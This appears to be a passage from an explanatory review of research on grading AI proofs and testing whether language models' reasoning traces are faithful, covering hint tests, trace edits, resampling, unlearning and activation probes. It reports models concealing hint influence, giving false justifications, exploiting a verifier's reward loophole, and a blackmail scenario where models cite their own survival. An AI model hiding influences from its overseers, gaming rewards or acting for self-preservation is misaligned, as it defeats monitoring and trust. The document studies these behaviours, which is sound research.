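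At first, they rewarded the verifier for matching the mark that a mathematician had given:

reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

This left a loophole, because if an expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier earned full reward for also giving 0.5, even if the fault it described did not exist. This was a version of the problem the researchers were trying to solve, a right answer with bad reasoning behind it. They trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks were no less accurate. But the model used to set the reward also gave these ratings, so the rise isn't independent evidence that the reports became more truthful.

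The model that wrote the proofs also had to mark its own work, and its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × accuracy of its own assessment

A worthless proof could therefore receive a reward of 0.24 if the model's self-assessment rated it worthless, but no reward if the self-assessment rated it perfect. The researchers also kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to grade, so that it could still grade the model's proofs as the model improved.

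The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results can't come from exploiting the verifier's weaknesses. Some of the report's other comparisons rely on the trained verifier, which makes them less convincing.

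This is the best evidence that training on judgments of reasoning can produce better reasoning. It doesn't show which precaution mattered, because DeepSeek's model was far larger than the one Tiwari and colleagues trained, and DeepSeek's verifier graded whole proofs and improved during training.

A doctor can skip a question that no longer matters, but a proof with a missing justification is incomplete. Thoroughness is therefore part of the construct when marking proofs, and DeepSeek's verifier deliberately takes off half a mark for omitted details. Markers can still disagree about which details a competent reader can supply.

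Automatic marks are only approximate, even when the grader has reference solutions and marking schemes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader of this kind, whose marks differed from experts' marks by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 7. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a new method with 14% less grading error than that grader.

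An average error of nearly one mark may be acceptable for comparing models over hundreds of proofs, because marks that are too high partly cancel out marks that are too low. These errors don't cancel in the same way during training, because the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of proof that the grader overrates.

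## How is the faithfulness of a model's reasoning tested?

A proof grader such as DeepSeek's verifier checks whether a model's reasoning is sound, but it can't detect whether the model used that reasoning to reach its conclusion.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example that helps separate the issues. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of the whole population that owns at least four. In its trace it multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, and it chose the right option, 7.2%. There are three things to ask about this trace:

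- **Is it correct?** Yes, as anyone with a calculator can confirm.
- **Did it cause the answer?** The model might have chosen 7.2% without writing the multiplication. To find out, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes.
- **Does it mention what influenced the answer?** If the prompt had included a professor's opinion that the answer was 7.2%, the trace might have left out its influence. Researchers test this by planting such hints.

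Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean either that a model's reasoning causes its answer or that the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. A reported faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the test used.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, which usually points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. The shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings took part in a similar test, except that a shopper remembers the first comparison and a model starts its second attempt with no memory of the first.

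Miles Turpin and others used this method in 2023 and found that hints changed models' answers even when the models' traces never mentioned the hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers extended the method to reasoning models in 2025. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The table covers the five hints that added text to the prompt. The sixth moved the target answer to the top of the list and rarely changed the models' answers.

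| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted answer | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

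The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer study's hints were more explicit, that its criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader, and that the model may have changed. Classifying the same traces a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

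The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch. A model that assigns two options almost equal probability may change its answer after any change to the prompt. In that case, there is no influence from the hint for the trace to report. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the hint would show how often this happens.

### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

People who use a reasoning model often see only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and the answers separately for words related to the hint, using almost the same set of cases.

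In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, words mentioning the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The trace-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

One question asked what percentage of Americans consider free media very important. The hint was that a stolen answer key listed option B. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated the hint in its trace and then answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1 referred to the hint in both its trace and its answer.

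The prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer, and a one-letter answer has no room for an explanation. Part of the gap may therefore come from the models following the instructions. Young found that one-letter answers accounted for most of the cases in the models with the largest gaps.

More worryingly, some answers gave a false explanation. In a medical question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1 argued for option B in its trace, but the hint favoured D. The model answered D and supported it with an argument about dilute urine that was not in the trace. A user who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that the hint had influenced it.

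The word search can miss a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems to know", and some of its keywords, including "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", could appear in a trace for unrelated reasons. Long traces are more likely than short answers to contain such accidental matches, so the search may exaggerate the difference.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

To find out whether a trace caused the answer, Lanham and colleagues changed the trace itself. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and made four kinds of change:

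- They cut the trace short after a given sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the answer was the same as before, the remaining sentences had not affected it.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace, in case the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss.
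- They replaced the whole trace with dots, in case the model benefited from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text contained.

Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and dots did not improve it. The results of the other two tests varied greatly between tasks. The second and third columns of the table give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or corrupted the trace.

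| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer almost all of the easy science questions without a reasoning trace, so there was little room for the trace to help. The trace changed many answers on the logic questions without making more of them correct.

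In the television problem, the researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the mistake and got 6%, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues write that the model often picked the nearest option in such cases, but 7.2%, the original answer, was slightly nearer. If the model had picked it, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had used the false number. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide a trace's influence on the answer.

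Larger models relied less on their traces in most of these tasks. This finding was influential, but it comes from 2023 models whose traces were about four sentences long.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses a task in which the effect of every edit is known. A model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the contents after each swap. For example, if the boxes contain A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the correct line is B, A, C, D. Xin replaces this line with a wrong one, such as C, A, B, D. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written line will continue with C, A, D, B, while a model that ignores the edit will write B, A, D, C.

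Xin tested 25 models on 1,800 problems each. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, 97–100% of the time. Part of this increase reflects ability, since a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit. But among the capable models, larger ones still followed the edit more often on problems where their own unedited steps had been right.

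This is the opposite of the 2023 trend, probably because the tasks differ. No capable model did better than chance on four or more swaps unless it wrote out the steps, whereas the larger models of 2023 could answer many of their questions directly. Following a wrong line is also only partly a good sign, because a careful solver would notice the mistake and correct it. Xin counted such corrections separately, and no model made them more than 6% of the time.

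### Running the model again from a chosen sentence

A model may ignore an edited sentence because it would never have written that sentence itself. In a resampling test, researchers instead stop the trace just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue many times and compare the answers it reaches.

If researchers change one sentence in a model's reasoning and rerun the model enough times, they can attribute any difference in its answers to that sentence. This works because a model that receives a question and the first three lines of a proof is in the same state as when it first wrote them. Researchers can't do this with a person, because a student who goes back to the third line still remembers the fourth and is more tired than before.

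Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 traces from a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, with 100 reruns for each sentence. The traces came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and had 144 sentences on average. The importance of a sentence is

importance = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum covers every final answer. For each answer, *q* is the share of reruns that reach it when the original sentence stays, and *p* is the share that reach it when a sentence with a different meaning replaces the original.

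One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, but 20 is a tempting answer because a base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits. Suppose 90% of reruns reach 19 when the trace contains a plan to check the result by another method, and 60% do when something else replaces the plan. If all the other reruns end in 20, the importance of the plan is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. A sentence would score zero if replacing it didn't change how often each answer came up.

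Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were the most important by this measure. When the researchers interrupted the model and forced an immediate answer, calculations appeared to matter most. These results are compatible because a model that has to answer at once needs the calculation already written out, but one that can continue will usually do the calculation anyway once it has the plan. The main analysis covers one model and ten problems of middling difficulty for that model, so the ranking may differ on easier or harder problems. The researchers also applied their methods to other models.

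Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to study hints that a model's trace never mentions. They asked a model each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. Repeating the runs made them much less likely to mistake chance for the hint's influence. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of that trace, and let it continue 100 times.

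The model reached the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was included, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

These traces helped cause the answer, although they left out the hint that shaped them. They would count as unfaithful on a hint test but could count as faithful on a test that removes the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar case by taking traces that had failed a hint test and replacing them with dots.

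Resampling can also test whether a reason the model does give affects its behavior. In a fictional scenario where models can resort to blackmail, some write that their own survival comes first. Macar and colleagues removed such sentences and resampled, repeating this whenever the model restated the idea. This had almost no effect on what the four models tested went on to do, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The statements about survival therefore look more like justifications than motives, at least in this scenario.

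The researchers also compared two ways of adding a thought to these traces, such as a doubt about the plan. Sentences they wrote by hand usually had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail completely. Tests that insert text the model didn't write may therefore underestimate how much a trace affects the outcome.

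### Comparing stated support with actual dependence

A trace presents some steps as following from others. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, published a method in November for checking whether the model's own predictions follow the same structure. A language model first works out which earlier steps logically support each step. The researchers then measure how much those supporting steps help the model to predict the step, which they call D₂, and how much more the rest of the trace helps, which they call D₁. The score is

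unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

In the television problem, the multiplication supports the final answer. If the model predicts the answer as well from the multiplication alone as from the full trace, the score for the answer is zero. The score rises if the model's prediction also depends on a sentence that plays no part in the calculation.

To check the method, Liu and colleagues gave a model its own earlier answer, said that an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention the hint. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the average score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on competition mathematics, from 2.9% to 6.2% on harder mathematics, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require combining several facts. When they gave the model a secret outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole trace rose, as they had predicted.

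These results support using the method to compare large groups of traces, but the differences are too small to justify calling any single trace unfaithful. The scores also weren't consistently related to whether the answers were right, so checking correctness can't replace testing faithfulness.

### Erasing a step from the model's weights

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides tests of reasoning traces into contextual, parametric and mechanistic tests. Roughly, researchers change the text in contextual tests, change the model's weights in parametric tests, and examine the model's internal activity in mechanistic tests.

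Changing a model's weights addresses a weakness of editing its reasoning trace. Suppose a model predicts that a metal spoon will get hot in soup, and its trace includes the sentence "metal conducts heat". If researchers delete that sentence, the model may still give the right answer because it learned the fact in training.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to erase the fact from the model itself. They briefly train the model to make the important words in one sentence of the trace less likely, then ask the question again without any reasoning trace. If the answer changes, they conclude that the sentence described knowledge the model had been using. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model each time, and call the trace faithful if any erasure changes the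 answer.

The experiment covered four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and four sets of up to 250 questions. Between 22% and 71% of traces counted as faithful, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this rate was higher than the rate found by adding mistakes to the text.

The erasures were fairly precise. When the researchers asked the altered models 20 other questions from the same set, between 95% and 99.5% of the answers stayed the same, and the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

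Tutek and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, because an answer may stay the same if the erasure failed or if the model had a second sound way to reach it. But the rate could also be too high. If each erasure had an independent 2% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-sentence trace would have about a 10% chance of passing the test by accident.

The test also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. This excludes problems like Xin's box swaps, which the model can't solve without a trace. A supervisor would most want to trust the trace on these problems.

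### Comparing the trace with internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. One tool for interpreting them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers treat each feature as a concept and often have a language model describe it.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues present a test that uses this tool. They run a model once with a trace and once without, and list the concepts that are active in both runs when it gives its answer. They then remove these concepts from the run without a trace and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall means that the answer depended on those concepts.

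Across five models and four sets of questions, the two runs generally shared many concepts, but the amount of overlap was a weak predictor of how much the concepts affected the answer. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated. Finding the same concepts in both runs is therefore poor evidence that they produced the answer. Some concepts that did affect the answer never appeared in the written trace.

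Removing the same number of other concepts, chosen at random, had almost no effect, which supports the test. However, removing the strongest concepts, chosen without regard to the trace, had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. The shared concepts may therefore matter because they are strong, regardless of any connection to the trace. Like the erasure test, this one covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace.

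*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes VERITAS, a method from October that looks for signs of unfaithfulness throughout the trace. It translates the activations at each stage into the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. The researchers compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find the words that best separate the two, then train a simple classifier on the pattern. In faithful traces, for example, the activations stayed closer to words such as "text", "provided" and "assess".

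The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged about 0.74 across five sets of labelled traces. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing would give 0.50. Language models that judged the same traces by reading them averaged between 0.50 and 0.58, but these models were small (7 or 8 billion weights), and a stronger one might do better.

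A more serious limitation is that the researchers took all the activations from two models that read the finished traces, which more than ten different models had written. In most cases, then, the classifier used activations from a model that hadn't written the trace. It may still be a useful detector, but it can't show directly how the original model reached its answer. To learn that, researchers would have to record each model's activations while it writes its own trace, which they can do with any open-weight model.

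## Do tests of faithfulness measure faithfulness?

Hint tests, edited traces and erased facts all produce a score that researchers call faithfulness. Like any process indicator, the score needs evidence that it reflects the construct. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes the evidence needed when psychologists test language models. Lin calls the framework dual-validity because it combines psychometric standards for what a score means with experimental standards for causal claims.

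The framework borrows a strict condition from earlier work on validity. A measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the person or system tested and if changes in it cause changes in the score. A faithfulness score should therefore rise when a trace becomes more faithful and stay the same when the trace only becomes longer or more fluent.

Lin also asks for response-process evidence, which is evidence that the mechanism behind a response is the one the interpretation assumes. A plausible trace doesn't provide this, because a different mechanism could have produced the same text. Lin calls this mechanistic substitution and compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's posture. Similarly, a model might write "let me check this" because solutions in its training data often contain that phrase, even if the check has no effect on its answer.

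Experiments that change the trace or the model provide better evidence of faithfulness than reading the trace does. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a decision can match a model's written steps even if the model reached it by a shortcut.

### Two judges, one set of traces

In a hint test, a person or a program has to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Suppose two judges read the same 100 traces, with these invented results:

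| | Judge B: acknowledged | Judge B: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: acknowledged | 55 | 25 |
| Judge A: not acknowledged | 5 | 15 |

Judge A would report a faithfulness rate of 80% and judge B a rate of 60%. They agree on 70% of the traces, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two unrelated judges with these rates would both say yes 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6) and both say no 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4), so they would agree 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

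κ = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.32

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of classifying the 10,276 traces from the earlier hint study. A search for 38 word patterns gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the traces in which the search had found nothing. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%, the figure reported in the earlier study.

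The gap was widest for the hint about a Stanford professor's opinion, where the search and panel accepted 97.3% of traces and Sonnet accepted 53.9%. Sonnet was applying a stricter standard, since the search and panel accepted all but two of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted. Kappa was only 0.06, close to the value expected by chance, but with overall rates this far apart it could not have been higher than about 0.064.

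Many of the disputed traces mention the professor's choice, then present an independent analysis that reaches the same answer. The word search counts the mention, while Sonnet treats it as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. For a hint test, Sonnet's stricter reading seems better. The model had chosen a different answer without the hint, so it is doubtful that its analysis was independent.

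The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young's study had no human labels, so it can't show which classifier was most accurate.

An AI judge can also agree with human labels most of the time and still be poor at identifying which traces mention a hint. The judge used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* agreed with manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. If these figures describe the same traces, about 16% mentioned the hint, and a judge that marked none of them would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time.

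### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking convergent and discriminant evidence together with a multitrait-multimethod table, which shows the correlations between several attributes, each measured in several ways.

The example below measures two attributes, faithfulness and correctness, by two methods. In the first, an AI judge reads a trace and rates both. In the second, researchers rerun the model, measuring faithfulness by whether a sentence affects the answer and correctness by how many continuations reach the right answer. The numbers are invented, and those on the diagonal are reliabilities.

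| | Faithfulness, judge | Correctness, judge | Faithfulness, reruns | Correctness, reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, judge | 0.85 | | | |
| Correctness, judge | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| Faithfulness, reruns | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | |
| Correctness, reruns | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The two measures of faithfulness have a correlation of 0.25. Campbell and Fiske's criteria require this number to be:

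- clearly above zero, which it is if the sample is large enough
- higher than the correlations between different attributes measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.30), which it isn't
- higher than the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method (0.70 and 0.35), which it isn't

The judge's ratings of faithfulness and correctness correlate at 0.70, so they may mostly reflect one overall impression of the trace. Someone who looked only at the judge's high reliability would miss this.

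Random error can also lower correlations. Lin notes that a measure's correlation with a perfect criterion can't exceed the square root of its reliability. When both measures contain error, the limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, here √(0.85 × 0.75), or about 0.80. Random error alone therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.25.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these criteria to measures of six personality facets in users simulated by language models. On one dataset, 99% of 360 comparisons passed the first criterion, but only 68% passed all three.

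### Expert labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven methods of detecting unfaithful traces against the labels two experts gave to over 1,000 traces from four models. The experts could not observe the models' computations, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps. Their final agreement (kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.97, but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Two experts working separately would probably agree less.

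The researchers report an F1 score for each method, which combines the share of flagged traces that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged. Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, the average score was 32 for random guessing, 36 for removing steps, 45 for adding mistakes, and 62 for an AI judge that read the whole trace.

This doesn't establish that AI judges are the best measure of faithfulness. The judge and the experts both read the text for signs of bad reasoning, so some of their agreement may come from using the same method. Removing a step tests whether the answer depends on it, which the experts could not observe.

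The experts' labels are also correlated with whether the answer was right (about 0.29). They called 52% of traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Some correlation is reasonable, since a model might be more likely to invent a justification when it doesn't know the answer. But contradictions and skipped steps are also signs of poor reasoning, so the experts may have called some traces unfaithful that were only mistaken.

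*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reanalysed these labels using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.50. A detector that used only whether the answer was wrong scored between 0.62 and 0.75 (a 95% interval). One based on removing steps scored between 0.58 and 0.73, but only after the researchers reversed its scores. Before that, it tended to rate the traces that experts called unfaithful as more faithful.

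### A known truth

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid expert labels by controlling what models treat as fact. In one example, they make one copy of a model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

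A good test should give the matching explanation a higher score. The table shows how often each of four tests did so. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Change to the explanation | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Cut it short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
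| Reword it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On fact-checking, the test that replaces the explanation with dots worked well for Qwen but usually favoured the wrong explanation for Gemma. Rewording was the most dependable test, beating chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model, though never by much. No test beat chance on questions that required multi-step reasoning.

These are poor results, but the experiment has weaknesses. The researchers mostly tried to change beliefs by adding false statements to the prompt, which often seems to have failed on a task about analogies. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves, and models may be less affected by text they didn't generate. Some yes-or-no tests scored close to zero, probably because they often gave both explanations the same score, which counted as a failure.

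*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also checked its measures against an external criterion. One measure compared a model's predictions with and without the trace. Removing the trace should have mattered more for the more faithful of two models, but it mattered less.

### Training for one test and measuring with another

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one test of faithfulness, then checked whether their scores on other tests improved. If two tests measure the same attribute, training that increases the attribute should raise scores on both.

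Training on tests that edit the trace improved scores on the erasure test in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the erasure test improved scores on the other tests in 47 of 55. The tests that edit the trace were less consistent with one another. Training on one of them improved scores on another in 45 of 72 cases on elementary science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions.

Training models to respond to inserted mistakes lowered their scores on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a model passes the rewording test by keeping its answer when the text changes, but passes the other editing tests by changing its answer. The training could make a model more sensitive to every edit, including harmless ones.

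Improvement on several tests doesn't prove greater faithfulness either. Accuracy on the science questions also rose in every configuration, so some of the shared gains may come from better reasoning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists, and say they tested whether the measures agree but did not try to validate them.

### Does silence about a hint show unfaithfulness?

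A trace that omits a hint can mislead its reader. If the hint was a professor's opinion and it changed the model's answer, but the trace contains only chemical reasoning, the reader will think that reasoning determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes traces as useful partly because they can contain things that a model leaves out of its answer, which might reveal deception, but traces can't serve this purpose if they omit the same things.

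*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that traces explain how models reach their answers. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that an incomplete trace isn't necessarily unfaithful. A student might explain their choice of university by describing the course and not mention that a friend was going there too, but the course may still have influenced the choice. A network's computation involves many influences at once, so any short account of it has to leave some out.

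The paper supports this with causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If leaving the hint out but using the trace written with it raises the probability from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

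The professor hint had a positive indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention it. This agrees with the resampling experiment, in which such traces also helped to produce the answers. But in a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, a hint in the question's metadata had a negative indirect effect.

The researchers also sampled many traces for each question. With one model, Gemma, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that individual traces were often incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance for 16 traces would be 89%, and a supervisor who read a single trace would usually learn nothing about the professor. More sampling made little difference for other kinds of hint in the small models, which is some evidence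 that it doesn't always help.

If the hint test is meant to measure whether a model discloses a known influence, a trace that doesn't mention the hint fails. The test is too narrow to measure faithfulness in general, a problem called construct underrepresentation, because a trace could mention the hint and misdescribe everything else.

Hint tests are also informative only when models use the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, making the tests less informative. The post argues that such tests still mostly work.

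### Useful without being faithful

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether a trace contains enough information for a reader to detect what the model is doing. The researchers chose mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave it a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

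In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". The model writes in its trace that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace gives a false source for the numbers, so it fails a strict test of faithfulness. But it shows the calculation, and a reader would have good reason to suspect a clue.

Some clues were too complex for the models to use without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the question, trace and answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clues were simple enough to use without a trace.

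A chain of thought's usefulness, unlike its faithfulness, depends on who is reading it and what they want to know. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers despite misleading hints in 67–76% of cases, often without mentioning the hint. If the hint had no influence, a chain of thought can omit it and still be faithful, but a supervisor looking for attempts to manipulate the model would want to know about it.

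METR's detector may have had an easier task than a supervisor would have. The runs with clues used questions the model couldn't solve, while those without clues used questions it had solved at least once. A series of failed attempts followed by a sudden right answer could therefore reveal that the model had used a clue. The detector might do worse if a model used a clue on a question it could almost solve.

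False alarms would also be a problem if the behaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with these accuracy rates would flag about 39 of every 1,000 runs, and only one of those flagged would have used a clue.

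## What has been learned by applying these methods to AI models?

A trace can be informative without being faithful, so some researchers describe how the text is organised rather than whether it is faithful. They use a method from studies of people thinking aloud, in which a coder reads a transcript and gives each remark a label from a fixed list.

### Coding traces into episodes

In 1985 Alan Schoenfeld, who studied how people learn mathematics, described problem solving as a sequence of episodes. He based this on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud while they worked on unfamiliar problems. His episodes were read, analyze, plan, implement, explore and verify. A later addition, monitor, covers solvers' remarks about their own progress.

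In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these labels to DeepSeek-R1. They trained people to label 3,087 sentences from its answers to 38 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. A sentence announcing the next step counts as planning, and "But wait, hold on" counts as monitoring.

Because hand coding is slow, GPT-4.1 was also tested on the labeling. On a test set containing 30% of the data, it chose the same label as the human coders 80.5% of the time (kappa 0.76). But with the same kind of instructions, it matched only 68.1% of labels over the whole dataset, which implies about 63% on the other 70%. The 80.5% figure may therefore be too optimistic.

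GPT-4.1 also overused the verification label, applying it to 28% of the test sentences, compared with 20% for the human coders. It often labelled analysis and calculation as verification. Anyone who used its labels to measure how often a model checks its work would overestimate it by about two-fifths.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, covered 15 models, 100 competition problems and 410,991 sentences. GPT-5 coded the sentences, with an extra label for giving the answer. It agreed with people on 86% of 7,067 sentences (kappa 0.83), although these came from only nine problems. The table shows the percentage of text in four of the eight episodes. Length is in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

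| Model | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 36 | 9 | 10 | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 9,897 |
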